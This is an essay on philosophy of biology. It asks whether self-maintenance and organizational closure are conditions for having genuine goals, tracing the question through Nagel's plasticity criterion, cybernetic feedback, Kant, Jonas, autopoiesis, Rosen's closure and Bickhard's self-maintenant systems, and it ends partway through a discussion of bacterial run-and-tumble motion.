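# Self-maintenance and organizational closure as conditions on genuine goals

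## How a goal differs from a tendency to settle, from Kant to Jonas

A system maintains itself when its own activity helps to keep up the conditions of its existence. A cell, for example, takes in food and uses the energy to rebuild the membrane and enzymes that let it feed. Several schools in philosophy and theoretical biology hold that only systems of this kind have goals of their own. We can call this claim the self-maintenance condition. Most versions add organizational closure, which means that the system's parts or processes depend on one another in a circle, each helping to produce or maintain others. The condition grew out of debates about living things, though some writers now use it to argue that AI systems, which do not metabolize, have no goals of their own.

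The condition responds to a puzzle about end states. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls about and comes to rest at the bottom. A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is too cold and off when it is warm enough, which keeps the temperature near the setting whatever the weather. A bacterium in a dish with sugar at the centre moves towards the sugar from wherever it starts, and soon resumes its approach if small currents push it off its path. All three tend towards a final state, yet most people would say that the bacterium is pursuing something and the marble isn't, and would hesitate over the thermostat.

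### The plasticity criterion, and why the marble passes

In the mid-twentieth century, several authors tried to define goal-directedness without mentioning minds. Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), explained it in terms of flexible behaviour, in which a system changes what it does, in relation to its target, so as to reach the target. The American philosopher of science Ernest Nagel developed this idea into its best-known version, first in 1961 and again in lectures of 1977. He identified two marks of goal-directed behaviour, plasticity and persistence. Behaviour is plastic if the system can reach the end state by alternative paths or from different starting positions. It is persistent if the system adjusts, within limits, to disturbances that would otherwise keep it from getting there. Both involve reaching the same end by varying means, so "the plasticity criterion" will refer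 to both here.

Nagel's stock example was the water content of mammalian blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. The kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it, and both rates change when the animal drinks or sweats. The general definition covers any system that can be described by a set of variables and is in some state G. The system is organized towards G if, when a change in one variable would by itself take the system out of G, the other variables respond so that it returns to G or starts to return. The wider the range of changes the system can offset, the more strongly it is organized towards G.

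The marble is plastic because it reaches the bottom of the bowl from any point on the side, by a straight run or a long spiral. It is persistent because it comes back when flicked away. It also meets the general definition. In a smooth bowl with radius of curvature R, the disturbance is a push that moves a marble of mass m a small distance x from the lowest point. A second variable, the force along the surface, immediately becomes roughly −mgx/R, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and the minus sign means that the force points back to the bottom. This restoring force is proportional to x. Friction damps the motion, and x returns to zero.

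Nagel objected to this result because it would make nearly every process that settles down "goal-directed", and the word would no longer distinguish anything. He therefore added a third requirement, that the variables be independent of one another, or "orthogonal". Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, traces this requirement to Sommerhoff and calls it somewhat obscure. The marble in the bowl fails it because physical law fixes the restoring force for each displacement, so a marble one centimetre up the side cannot be free of that force. The Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that throttles a steam engine when it runs too fast, meets it. When the governor is disconnected, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms. One responds to the other only because of how the builder connected them.

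In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau gives counterexamples to successive versions of this requirement. If a pendulum hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature, two independent variables govern it. If a pendulum has a steel bob with a magnet underneath, two independent forces restore it. Neither pendulum has a goal. The neatest counterexample compares an engine's governor with a marble in a bowl. If disconnecting the governor shows that the engine's construction does the balancing, then smashing the bowl shows the same about the marble, because displacing the marble no longer produces a restoring force. Bedau went on to add balloons, generators and a link to the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge, which made the pendulum more complicated but did not give it a goal.

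Another option is to accept that the marble is goal-directed, but only slightly. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree and propose ways to measure it. Their persistence score measures how much likelier than chance a thing is to move towards the goal after a disturbance, and their plasticity score compares the length of its path with that of a perfectly direct one. They tried both on bacteria and on a person following a heat gradient. The scores are useful for comparing species, but they can't distinguish marbles from bacteria. A marble in a bowl of honey slides straight to the bottom and would presumably score better than any bacterium, which wanders. Lee and McShea acknowledge this limit. They set no cut-off, and they intend the measures for systems that people already agree to call goal-directed.

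That agreement is a weakness in the whole debate. As Okasha points out, Nagel and his opponents assumed they knew which cases were genuine and tested their definitions against those verdicts. The marble is a counterexample only for someone who shares their verdict on it. Still, Nagel's two marks of goal-directedness, persistence and plasticity, remain in use. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) defines goal-directedness by them and requires no intention behind either.

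### Purpose as feedback

An earlier definition, from *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow 1943), treats the marble differently. The paper is one of the founding papers of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. It classifies an object's behaviour by input and output alone, ignoring what the object is made of. Behaviour is active if the object is the source of the energy it puts out, and passive if all that energy comes straight from the input, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. Purposeful behaviour is teleological if it is controlled by negative feedback, in which the object receives signals from the goal showing how far off it is and acts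 to reduce the error.

The marble fails the first test, which requires active behavior, because the hand that lifted it supplied the energy. A clock is active but does not run towards a final condition. A torpedo that homes in on its target passes every test, as does a thermostat taken together with its furnace. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also applies the scheme to animals. A machine whose feedback overcorrects swings further and further to either side of its target, and patients with cerebellar disease do much the same when they try to bring a glass of water to their lips. From this similarity, the paper tentatively suggests that the cerebellum's main job is to control feedback in voluntary movement.

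Rosenblueth and colleagues held that all purposeful behaviour needs signals from the goal at some time, yet they also described a class of purposeful behaviour without feedback. Their example was a snake's strike at a frog, which is too fast for the eye to correct. The two claims are consistent if the snake gets its signals beforehand, while it takes aim. A harder case for their view, which Lee and McShea take from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, is a person searching for the philosopher's stone. The search has a goal even though the stone doesn't exist and so can't send signals.

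"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) calls a target-seeking torpedo "intrinsically purposeful" because seeking a target is part of how it works, whereas a gun will fire at random if someone points it at random. The phrase doesn't imply that the torpedo has a stake in the outcome, and it would be odd if it had one, since it reaches its final condition by destroying itself. In later usage, a goal is intrinsic if a system has it because of what the system is and does, and extrinsic if the system serves it for someone else, as a knife serves cutting. A torpedo can therefore be intrinsically purposeful in the 1943 sense and have only extrinsic goals.

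### Staying put and staying alive

The marble also differs from the bacterium in a way that neither definition captures. Once it lies at the bottom of the bowl, it needs no energy to stay there. If the bowl were sealed in a box with no supply of energy, the marble would be in the same place a century later. It is at equilibrium, the state in which all the forces balance and no process is running. An active bacterium sealed in the same way would sooner or later run out of fuel and fall apart.

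The entropy of a system, loosely its disorder, changes because processes inside produce entropy and because the system exchanges entropy with its surroundings. In symbols, dS = dᵢS + dₑS, and the second law says that the internal term dᵢS is never negative. In a steady state, dS is zero. At equilibrium, both terms on the right are also zero, and the system needs no exchange to stay as it is. Far from equilibrium, where a living cell remains from birth to death, the internal term is always positive, so the system lasts only as long as it sends out entropy at the same rate, which requires a continual flow of energy or matter.

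The thermostat does not fit neatly into either category. It keeps the room warmer than the street, a difference that would vanish without fuel, so it holds the room away from equilibrium. But the thermostat itself is a stable piece of metal and plastic that would last just as well switched off, whereas a bacterium that stops working breaks down.

Nonliving systems can also be far from equilibrium. Bedau mentions the whirlpool over a bathtub drain, which exists only while water runs into it. Because it depends on a supply, it resembles the bacterium more than the marble does, but it is harder to say that the whirlpool does anything to secure that supply. Sachs (2022), in *Naturalized Teleology*, uses this difference to distinguish organisms. Favourable circumstances can temporarily lower entropy in some region, but in an organism, the organism's own activity lowers it.

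### Kant's natural purposes and Jonas's torpedo

The idea that an organism's activity goes back into the organism is much older than thermodynamics. Its classic statement is in Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Judgment* (1790), which describes organisms as "natural purposes". *With Kant, Beyond Kant* sets out the two requirements for a natural purpose. The first, which artefacts also meet, is that each part is possible only through its relation to the whole. A watch spring, for example, makes sense only as part of a watch. But the watch's purpose is extrinsic, because the whole first existed as an idea in the watchmaker's head. The second requirement is that the parts combine into a whole because they are "reciprocally cause and effect of their form", not because a designer arranged them. A watch does not meet this requirement, because one wheel moves another but does not make it.

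Kant's example was a tree, which he saw as both cause and effect of itself in three ways. It produces another tree of its kind. It produces itself as an individual by turning formless nutrients into wood and leaf as it grows. Its parts also preserve one another, so the loss of one threatens the rest. This made the tree a third kind of thing, distinct from mere matter, which has no purposes, and from artefacts, which have the purposes of their makers and users.

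Kant can be cited in support of the self-maintenance condition, but he did not think he had discovered real purposes in nature. He held that human beings cannot make sense of organisms without judging them as if they were purposive. He called the idea of purpose "regulative", meaning that it guides research into organisms but is no part of what physics shows to be there. He also thought it absurd to hope for a Newton who would explain even a blade of grass by mechanical laws. Present-day philosophers who build on Kant claim more than he allowed. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, argue that the mutual dependence between an organism's activity and its existence is an ordinary causal fact, and that this fact is enough to make talk of an organism's goals literally true.

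Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, came between Kant and these heirs. He attacked cybernetics in an essay of the early 1950s, which he reprinted in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). In Sachs's reconstruction, the central thought experiment begins with a torpedo steered to its target by a human pilot inside. The purpose is the pilot's, and the torpedo is an instrument. The pilot is then replaced by a regulator that links the sensors to the rudder. The torpedo may follow exactly the same course, but the regulator is one more mechanical part, as unable to hold off its own decay as the casing is. Jonas saw no reason to think that the purpose had passed to the regulator or to the torpedo as a whole. The torpedo still serves the purpose of whoever launched it.

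Jonas argued that the torpedo lacks need. An organism constantly replaces its material, so it doesn't depend on any particular bit of matter, but it can never stop taking in more. He called this condition "needful freedom". On his view, feedback may be necessary for animal purpose, but no amount of it is enough to make anything matter to the animal.

Without that answer, replacing the pilot with a regulator proves little. The replacement shows where the torpedo's purpose came from, but something made for another's purpose can still have goals of its own, as a child does even if its parents had it in order to get an heir. The argument therefore also needs the premise that only something with needs can have a purpose, and anyone who already considers the torpedo purposeful will reject it. Jonas supported the premise from experience. He argued that because we are living bodies, we know need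 from the inside and can recognize it in a lion or a maple tree, whereas an all-knowing physicist with no body would see only particles. Sachs thinks that Jonas was right about cybernetics but wrong to conclude that science has no room for needful freedom, since an account of how organisms are organized can explain it. Most later defenders of the condition have relied on some such account succeeding.

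### The amended criterion and three claims to keep apart

With Kant's circle and Jonas's need in hand, one can write the self-maintenance condition as an addition to the plasticity criterion. A system S has G as a goal of its own only if:

1. S tends towards G from different starting points and by different means, and
2. S's activity helps to keep up the conditions of S's own existence.

The marble meets the first clause but not the second, because rolling to the bottom does nothing to keep it in existence. A marble glued to the rim would last as long, or a little longer, since nothing would rub against it. The bacterium meets both clauses, because the sugar it reaches fuels the repair of the cell and its next swim.

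Excluding the marble doesn't require the amended criterion, since the distinction between active and passive behaviour in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) already does that. The second clause matters because it also excludes the thermostat and the torpedo, which cybernetics had counted as goal-directed. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" did not set out to exclude them, but it doesn't follow that the paper was wrong. It was about goal-directedness, a property of behaviour that the torpedo has, whereas the amended criterion is about whose goal it is.

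The second clause is also vague. A thermostat in a mountain hut may keep its own circuits from cracking in the frost, in which case its activity helps slightly to keep it in existence. Defenders will want to exclude this case as an accident of where somebody hung the device, but to do so they have to say which contributions count. Much of the later theory, from autopoiesis (the continual self-production of a system's components) onwards, bears on that question.

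People who argue about the condition often conflate three claims about what intrinsic goals require. The criterion as written expresses the weakest, the bearer reading, which says that whatever has goals must maintain itself but that the goals may be about anything. A salmon that swims up its home river to spawn and dies there fits this reading, since salmon maintain themselves. The content reading tightens the second clause so that S's pursuit of G must help to maintain S. Every intrinsic goal must then serve the system's own upkeep, so the salmon's last journey is at least a problem. Mossio and Bich adopt the content reading when they write that for biological systems goal and existence are "one and the same thing". The content reading entails the bearer reading, but a counterexample to the content reading does not refute the bearer reading.

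The remaining claim is the converse, that whatever maintains itself has goals. Neither reading implies it. Bedau's whirlpool counts against at least the crude form of the claim, on which depending on a supply is enough. Water keeps the whirlpool going, but in Bedau's view the water is not *good* for it, because a whirlpool has no interests, whereas a plant can be better or worse off whatever anyone else thinks of it. He therefore repaired the plasticity criterion by requiring instead that the behaviour benefit something. If the marble and bowl are built into an animal as its organ of balance, the same rolling belongs to a goal-directed system, although the physics has not changed. Mossio and Bich also deny that causal circularity is sufficient by itself, and they report that theorists disagree about whether whirlpools and similar systems determine themselves even minimally.

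Some arguments from the condition go further and class whatever fails it with reflexes. A reflex is a fixed response to a stimulus and does not vary to secure an end. For example, a tap on the tendon below the kneecap makes the lower leg kick, but if the leg is held down, the body does not adjust to produce the kick another way. Nagel used this case against the biologist Ernst Mayr, who had defined goal-directed processes as those guided by an evolved program. According to Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Nagel objected that the knee jerk has such a program but isn't goal-directed, because it lacks persistence.

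Calling something a reflex therefore means that it fails the first clause of the amended criterion, which one can test by blocking its usual route to the end and watching what it does next. The second clause, self-maintenance, has no bearing on this test. The knee jerk is a reflex even though it occurs in an animal that maintains itself, and a torpedo turns with its target even though it does not maintain itself. So if the self-maintenance condition is true, proof that a device does not maintain itself would show that it has no goals of its own, but not whether its behavior is a reflex.

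## Self-production without purpose in Maturana, Varela and Rosen

Between 1958 and 1991, a handful of theorists gave the first exact statements of Kant's circle, in which the parts of an organism produce one another. They largely agreed about how a living thing is organized, but disagreed about whether this organization gives it goals.

### Piaget's closed cycle in an open system

The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy had argued that organisms are open systems, which keep exchanging matter and energy with their surroundings. He used this idea to explain a result from 1891, when Hans Driesch separated the cells of very young sea urchin embryos and found that they developed into complete animals. Driesch could think of no mechanical explanation and appealed to a guiding principle from Aristotle. Von Bertalanffy explained the result without one, because an open system can settle into the same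 steady state from many starting conditions. But this ability is only plasticity, and being an open system does not distinguish an organism from a whirlpool.

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who had trained as a biologist, thought that openness was only half of the description of a living system. Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026), in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, quote his 1967 objection that "if the system exists, then something like a closure intervenes". Piaget placed openness and closure on different levels. A cell is open because it takes in matter and energy from outside, but its processes form a closed cycle because the reactions that rebuild its enzymes need enzymes it already has. When the surroundings change, the organism can alter the details of the cycle while keeping its general scheme.

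Piaget expected closure to fill the role of final causes, the ends for which things happen. Mossio and Bich read him as saying that an organism's closed cycle determines its goal states, and that feedback amounts to purpose only when it belongs to such a cycle. This view is close to the self-maintenance condition, and Piaget published it several years before Maturana and Varela, who usually get the credit.

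### The definition of autopoiesis

From 1960 Humberto Maturana taught biology to medical students in Santiago, who kept asking what living things have had in common since life began. He could list features such as growth, heredity and reproduction, but he saw that he would have to know what a living thing was before he could tell when the list was complete. By 1969 he was describing living systems by the circular way in which they produce their components. He came up with the name "autopoiesis", meaning self-making, while talking to a friend about Don Quixote, who has to choose between arms (*praxis*, action) and letters (*poiesis*, making). He and his former student Francisco Varela worked out the definition in a 1973 essay, reprinted in *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (Maturana and Varela 1980).

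An autopoietic system, or "machine" as they call it, is a network of processes that produce, transform and destroy components. The components have to meet two conditions:

1. Through their interactions they continually regenerate the network of processes that produced them.
2. They make the system a concrete unit in the space where they exist, by marking out where the network runs.

"Machine" implies only that relations among parts explain the system, with no vital force. The word "processes" matters more. A crystal is defined by the arrangement of its atoms, so it would still be a crystal if everything in it stopped moving. A cell loses its autopoietic organization when its processes stop, even if every molecule is still in place. The first condition excludes a car, because none of the many processes in a running engine makes pistons. The second excludes a vat of chemicals that produce one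 another but have no boundary except the wall of the vat. Maturana (1978), in *Cognition*, made the boundary requirement more explicit by giving it its own clause.

The definition specifies a system's organization but not its structure. Organization means the relations that make a thing a member of its class, while structure means the actual components and all the actual relations between them. A caterpillar that turns into a butterfly changes its structure greatly but stays alive throughout, so its autopoietic organization has not changed. If it lost that organization, it would be dead. The definition does not mention carbon, because any components with suitable properties would do. It also does not mention energy, because Maturana and Varela assumed that if the components can exist and interact as required, the thermodynamic requirements must already be met.

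Maturana and Varela called a system allopoietic if it produces something other than itself. A car is one example, and a less obvious one is the ribosome, the particle in a cell that assembles proteins. A ribosome consists partly of proteins made by ribosomes, but other processes put it together. Helping to make things of its own kind therefore does not make a system autopoietic. People can also treat an autopoietic system as allopoietic, as when a farmer thinks of a cow as a device for turning grass into milk, but this does not change the cow's organization.

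This gives one answer to the problem of the thermostat in the mountain hut, which keeps its own circuits from cracking in the frost by heating the hut. The thermostat helps to preserve its parts but produces none of them, so it is not autopoietic. Maturana and Varela held that autopoiesis in physical space is necessary and sufficient for life. On their view, a mule is alive although it can't breed, because a unit has to exist before it can be reproduced. An artificial system that met the definition would also be alive.

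### The model of 1974

To show the organization at work in something simpler than a cell, Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, simulated a two-dimensional chemistry on a computer. Its space is a grid, and at the start one or more squares hold a catalyst and all the rest hold substrate, the raw material. A third kind of element, the link, appears only as the program runs. There are rules for production, bonding and decay:

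- If two adjacent squares next to a catalyst both hold substrate, the two substrate elements can combine into one link, which leaves a hole where the second element was. Each catalyst can produce at most one link per time step.
- Neighbouring links bond. A link can have no more than two bonds, so chains do not branch, and the angle between its bonds must be at least 90 degrees, so chains do not fold back sharply.
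- At every time step each link, free or bonded, has the same small chance of disintegrating back into substrate.

Everything except the bonded links also moves at random. Substrate moves into holes and can pass through a chain one link thick. Catalysts and free links push substrate aside as they move, but they cannot pass through a chain.

Suppose that a chain happens to close around a catalyst, forming a wall. Substrate seeps in through the wall, and the catalyst turns it into links, which cannot get out and so accumulate inside. Eventually a link in the wall decays and leaves a gap. If a free link drifts into the gap before the catalyst escapes, it bonds with the loose ends and repairs the wall. The wall thus keeps in the catalyst that makes the links needed to repair it.

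This works only within narrow limits. A wall needs about ten links to have any room inside, and Varela and colleagues found that lasting enclosures form only if each link's chance of decay is below about 0.01 per step. At that rate a wall of ten links loses one every ten steps on average, and a wall of thirty loses one every three or four. Large enclosures fall apart because repair can't speed up to match: substrate has to diffuse in, a link has to form, and that link has to reach the gap by chance.

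The published rules were incomplete, and for twenty-three years anyone who followed them to the letter would have failed to reproduce the most famous demonstration of autopoiesis. When McMullin and Varela (1997) reprogrammed the model, they found that it needed a further rule, "chain-based bond inhibition", which the 1974 paper had left out. They recovered it from the unpublished source code of an early version. The rule stops free links from bonding while they lie alongside an existing chain. Without it, links inside the enclosure bond to each other as soon as they meet, and since bonded links do not move, they never reach the gap. With the rule restored, self-repairing enclosures formed and persisted, so the fault was in the description, not in the idea.

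A second shortcoming is harder to fix. A real cell has to make its enzymes as well as its membrane, but nothing in the model produces the catalyst. As Rubin and colleagues point out, it comes from outside the system. The 1974 paper ends with a six-step key for deciding whether something is autopoietic, and the last step allows components that the system does not produce, provided that they are permanent and necessary participants in producing the others. The enclosure passes because of that allowance.

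### Why living systems have no goals on this view

Links move at random, and one that lands between two loose ends of the enclosure's wall bonds with them. This repairs the wall without the enclosure trying to keep it whole. Maturana and Varela thought that real organisms have no purposes either. Their 1973 essay devotes a chapter to getting rid of "teleonomy", a term that biologists such as Jacques Monod used for the apparent purposefulness of organisms, which these biologists traced to a genetic program. The chapter concludes that living systems are "purposeless systems".

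One of their reasons is based on what an organization consists of, namely relations between components and rules for how the components interact and change. The next state follows from the present state and the circumstances, so saying that the system aimed at that state adds nothing. In a schematic example from Maturana's introduction to the 1980 book, component A interacts with B, which triggers an interaction between B and C, which reduces the production of D. A interacts only with B, but someone looking at the whole may say that A controls the production of D. The relation of control comes from an observer who has compared the part with the whole, as do regulation, function and purpose.

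Maturana (1978), in *Biology of Language*, supports this with the notion of a structure-determined system, whose structure at each moment determines what changes it can undergo. An outside event can trigger one of these changes but can't determine what it will be. The system's operation depends only on its present state. Its history explains how it came to have its structure, but neither that history nor a future state plays any part in how it operates now. Maturana compares the nervous system to a pilot who lands in thick fog by instruments alone. The people on the ground describe this as a landing, but the pilot has only kept certain dials within certain readings and is puzzled when friends offer congratulations on a wonderful landing.

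Maturana treats mistakes, like purposes, as relative to an observer. In an example from *Cognition*, a dog carries off a slipper to play with, and an onlooker remarks that it doesn't know what slippers are for. Maturana replies that the dog has used the slipper as a toy and handled it perfectly well. The misuse exists only relative to what the onlooker expected. If this is right, an organism has no standard of its own by which its behaviour could go wrong.

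These arguments rule out a future state that causes the organism's present behaviour, but Rosenblueth and colleagues had already defined purpose without one. The homing torpedo's present state also determines its behaviour, and part of that state is a connection between sensor and rudder that reduces the error. So behaviour determined by present structure can still be goal-directed. The pilot is an awkward example for a related reason. Real pilots keep the dials within those readings in order to land, and Maturana has to imagine one who has never heard of flying.

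The point about observers is stronger. According to this argument, a purpose always involves a wider context, which an observer brings in. That is plausible for a car, since inspecting the engine won't reveal that somebody wants to get to work, but less plausible for an organism, where the relevant context is its own continued existence. Maturana and Varela's own definition includes the mutual dependence of the network and its components. If an observer may report that dependence as a fact about the system, it is unclear why the observer may not also report what a component contributes to it. Mossio and Bich make a similar objection. They think that Maturana and Varela were really arguing against genetic programs and explanations on the scale of evolution, and overlooked the possibility of grounding purpose in the closure of an individual organism.

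Some of the essay's wording sounds purposive, such as its claim that autopoietic systems "subordinate all changes to the maintenance of their own organization". Most of this is true by definition. A system that undergoes a change incompatible with its organization no longer exists, so any system that still exists has undergone only compatible changes, whether or not it aims at anything. But the essay also describes these systems as compensating for disturbances, which is more than having survived so far and is persistence in Nagel's sense. By his criterion, autopoietic systems that compensate in this way would be goal-directed. Maturana and Varela could reject that result only by holding that goal-directedness, too, belongs to the observer's description.

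Maturana and Varela did not hold the self-maintenance condition in their joint work of the 1970s, though people often trace it to them. They gave an unusually exact account of one way a system can maintain itself, but denied that this gave it goals. Unlike Kant and Jonas, they did not use purpose to distinguish organisms from artefacts, because they thought purpose belongs to how people describe what machines do and is not part of the organization of any machine, living or otherwise. On this view, it would be true that only self-maintaining systems have intrinsic goals, but only vacuously, because no system has them. The purposive reading of autopoiesis came later, after Varela had changed his mind.

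### Rosen's mappings

Robert Rosen, an American theoretical biologist, had already arrived at a circular organization through mathematics in 1958. His teacher Nicolas Rashevsky had urged biologists to "keep the organization and throw away matter", and Rosen took this literally. His (M,R)-systems (for metabolism and repair) represent the parts of an organism only as mappings, which are rules that assign an output to each input.

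Let A be the set of materials that a cell can take in and B the set of things it can make from them. Metabolism is then a mapping

f: A → B.

In the simplest case f is an enzyme, which turns a material *a* into a product *b*, so that f(*a*) = *b*. Enzymes wear out, however, and something has to replace f. Rosen assigned this to a second mapping, Φ, which makes f out of the products of metabolism:

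Φ: B → H(A, B), with Φ(*b*) = f.

Here H(A, B) stands for the set of mappings from A to B that the system can use. But Φ wears out as well. A third mapping, β, has to make it:

β: H(A, B) → H(B, H(A, B)), with β(f) = Φ.

Rosen's solution to the apparent regress, in which β needs a fourth mapping to replace it and so on without end, was to show that β need not be an additional part. Each repair mapping that the system could use turns the product *b* into some metabolic mapping. If no two of them turn *b* into the same one, then f can be traced back to the only repair mapping that could have produced it, Φ. This rule for getting from f back to Φ is what β had to be. So *b* already determines β, and because f makes *b*, the chain of replacements closes into a circle.

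The supposition is restrictive because it fails if two of the repair mappings give the same result for *b* and differ only for some other product. The mathematics also doesn't specify what β would be in a chemical system, so an example helps.

### A system that makes all its catalysts

Mossio and Bich, following the biochemist Athel Cornish-Bowden, describe the minimal case of Rosen's closure as a system that produces all the catalysts it needs. Three reactions are enough for such a system. In one example, the system is supplied with three simple molecules, S, T and U, which can join into larger ones, and each reaction needs a catalyst to run.

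| Reaction | Catalyst | Role |
|---|---|---|
| S + T → ST | STU | metabolism |
| ST + U → STU | SU | repair, which replaces STU |
| S + U → SU | STU | replacement of SU |

The system needs two catalysts, STU and SU, and both decay. The second reaction replaces STU, using the product of the first, and the third replaces SU. The third reaction also needs a catalyst. If that catalyst were a new molecule V, another reaction would have to make V, and that reaction would need its own catalyst, and so on. STU prevents this regress by catalysing the third reaction as well as the first. This second role of STU corresponds to β.

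S, T and U come from outside, so the system is open to matter, as Piaget required. Closure doesn't guarantee that the system will last, because it eventually stops if the catalysts decay faster than the reactions replace them. Nor does closure explain how the system began, since a vessel containing only S, T and U would never change.

Rosen put the distinction in Aristotle's terms. The material cause of the STU in the vessel is the ST and U it was made from, and its efficient cause is the SU that brought the reaction about. A system is closed to efficient causation if it produces everything that acts as an efficient cause in it. In *Life Itself* (1991), Rosen claimed that a material system is an organism if and only if it is closed in this sense. He also argued that no computer program could fully capture such a system.

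The two theories do not pick out the same systems. The 1974 enclosure makes its own boundary, but it is not closed to efficient causation, because nothing in it makes the catalyst. The three reactions make all their catalysts, but they would run just as well in an open beaker, with no boundary of their own, so they are not autopoietic. A living cell makes both its boundary and its catalysts. If life, or having goals, depends on circular organization, then which systems qualify depends on which kind of circular organization is meant.

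### Final causes restored

Aristotle had also recognized final causes, which physics had done without since Newton. Rosen thought closure brought them back. On his account, if x is an efficient cause of y, then y is the final cause of x. SU causes STU to be produced, so STU is what SU is for. No influence travels back in time, because Rosen's diagrams leave out time and show only which component depends on which.

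Taken alone, the rule would count far too many things as final causes. A hammer is an efficient cause of a horseshoe, so reading the relation backwards makes the horseshoe the final cause of the hammer. But the horseshoe does not help produce or maintain the hammer, and if the hammer is for making horseshoes, that is because of the smith. In the closed system, STU catalyses the production of SU, so what SU does helps explain why SU exists, without a designer or a user. Mossio and Bich regard this as the step that makes purpose scientifically respectable, though they complain that Rosen's account is too abstract to show what acts as an efficient cause in an actual organism. They later use the notion of a constraint to fill this gap.

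Maturana and Varela could have accepted every line of the table and still rejected the conclusion. When SU meets ST and U, STU forms. They would say that adding "SU is there for the sake of STU" only describes this one reaction by reference to the whole system. Rosen would agree that the description has to refer to the whole system, and would say that this is how organisms differ from mechanisms. They disagree about whether a component's place in a circle is part of what the component is, and no further detail about the chemistry could settle that.

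Even if Rosen is right, his final causes are not yet goals like the one the bacterium seems to have when it swims towards sugar. They belong to components, as pumping blood belongs to the heart, and they require no flexibility. If something blocks the third reaction, the remaining SU decays, STU production stops, and soon the whole system does too, because it has no other way of making SU and does nothing to find one. The system has final causes in Rosen's sense and maintains itself for as long as conditions allow, but it fails the first clause of the amended criterion, which requires varied means to the same end.

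## Bickhard on systems that keep themselves going

A set of reactions that is closed in Rosen's sense may have only one way of keeping itself going. Mark Bickhard, an American psychologist and philosopher, built a theory around systems that have more than one way and can switch between them. He set out to explain representation rather than goals. In *Representational Content in Humans and Machines* (1993), he asked how a state inside an animal or a machine can represent something, and be wrong about it, without an outside observer to interpret it. That raised the question of what it is for a process to succeed or fail, which he answered in terms of self-maintenance.

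### The candle flame

A flame, like a bacterium, lasts only while matter and energy flow through it. Some systems of this sort depend entirely on something external to maintain that flow. In *Function, Anticipation, Representation*, Bickhard mentions a chemical bath that stays far from equilibrium because electric pumps keep feeding it from reservoirs. When the pumps stop, the bath moves to equilibrium.

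Bickhard calls a candle flame "self-maintenant", meaning only that it helps to maintain the conditions it needs. Its heat keeps the temperature above the point at which the fuel burns, and melts and vaporizes more wax for fuel. The hot gas rises, which carries off waste and draws in fresh oxygen from below. The flame depends on a candle and air that it does not make.

He then defines function by self-maintenance. In the 1993 version, a consequence C of some pattern of processes P is functional if it makes P likelier to exist in the future. In symbols,

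Pr(P exists later | C) > Pr(P exists later | no C).

This formula covers new instances of the pattern as well as the survival of the old one, so a salmon's fatal swim upriver serves a function because it leads to more salmon. In *Function, Anticipation, Representation*, a process serves a function only by helping to maintain a particular system that is far from equilibrium, and the swim does not help maintain the salmon. Christensen and Bickhard, in *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function* (2002), also count species as systems that generate themselves, through reproduction, so the swim could serve the species. But it would be odd to call spawning the salmon's own goal on these grounds.

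The thermostat in the mountain hut protects its own circuits from frost by heating the hut. Under the 1993 formula, this heating would count as functional for the thermostat. It would not count under the later, narrower definition, which covers only systems that are far from equilibrium, because the thermostat is not such a system.

How much a system must contribute to its own maintenance is harder to say. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, the resulting squeal helps sustain itself, but the amplifier supplies nearly all the energy. Christensen and Bickhard contrast this with a cell, which has its own machinery for converting energy and repairing damage. They set no threshold, and a candle flame, which burns on a candle someone else made, isn't obviously closer to the cell than to the squeal. Hurricanes raise the same difficulty, which theorists of constraints later took up.

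Critics doubt that the flame is a good place to start. *Living systems* opens by observing that nobody thinks a flame consumes wax because it seeks to preserve itself. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, argues that being far from equilibrium does not by itself make a system purposive. Bickhard could agree with both, since he claims only that the flame's heat serves a function for the flame, not that the flame seeks anything. But he does hold that functions are normative, meaning that a process can succeed or fail at them. If a flame going out is simply one event following another, rather than a failure, his account is wrong from its first step.

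### The bacterium's second option

A flame has no other process to switch to if someone douses it. Bickhard calls a system *recursively* self-maintenant if it tends to maintain its own ability to maintain itself. Such a system needs at least two self-maintaining processes, a way to tell conditions apart, and a switch that activates the process suited to the conditions. It also needs parts that stay fixed during the switching, because a switch that changed as fast as the things it controlled would be useless.

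Bickhard's example is a bacterium that keeps swimming while the sugar around it increases and tumbles when the sugar decreases. Biologists know this behaviour in detail from *Escherichia coli*. The biophysicist Howard Berg built a microscope whose stage moved to keep a single swimming cell in view. Quanta Magazine's *What Physical Life Force Turns Biology's Wheels* (2026) recounts that the record of the stage's movements gave the cell's path. The cell alternated between runs, in which it swam roughly straight, and tumbles, in which it rolled about and ended up facing another way.

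A track published in 1972, which Lecuit (2022), in *Collective motility in bacteria*, reproduces, has 26 runs in 29.5 seconds at a mean speed of 21.2 micrometres per second. That leaves just over a second for each run and the tumble after it. According to Wikipedia's *Run-and-tumble motion*, the durations of runs follow an exponential distribution with a mean τ of about one second, so the chance that a run lasts longer than t seconds is

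e^(−t/τ).

About 37 per cent of runs last more than a second and 5 per cent more than three. With this distribution, a cell that has been swimming for two seconds is no more likely to tumble in the next instant than one that has just set off. A tumble takes about a tenth of a second.

Rotary motors turn the cell's flagella, the long filaments that propel it. When the motors all turn one way, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell forward, and when some reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles. Atlas of Science's *How bacteria swim* explains that the motors usually run on a flow of protons into the cell. The cell has to pump those protons out again, so swimming uses energy that the cell replaces from food.

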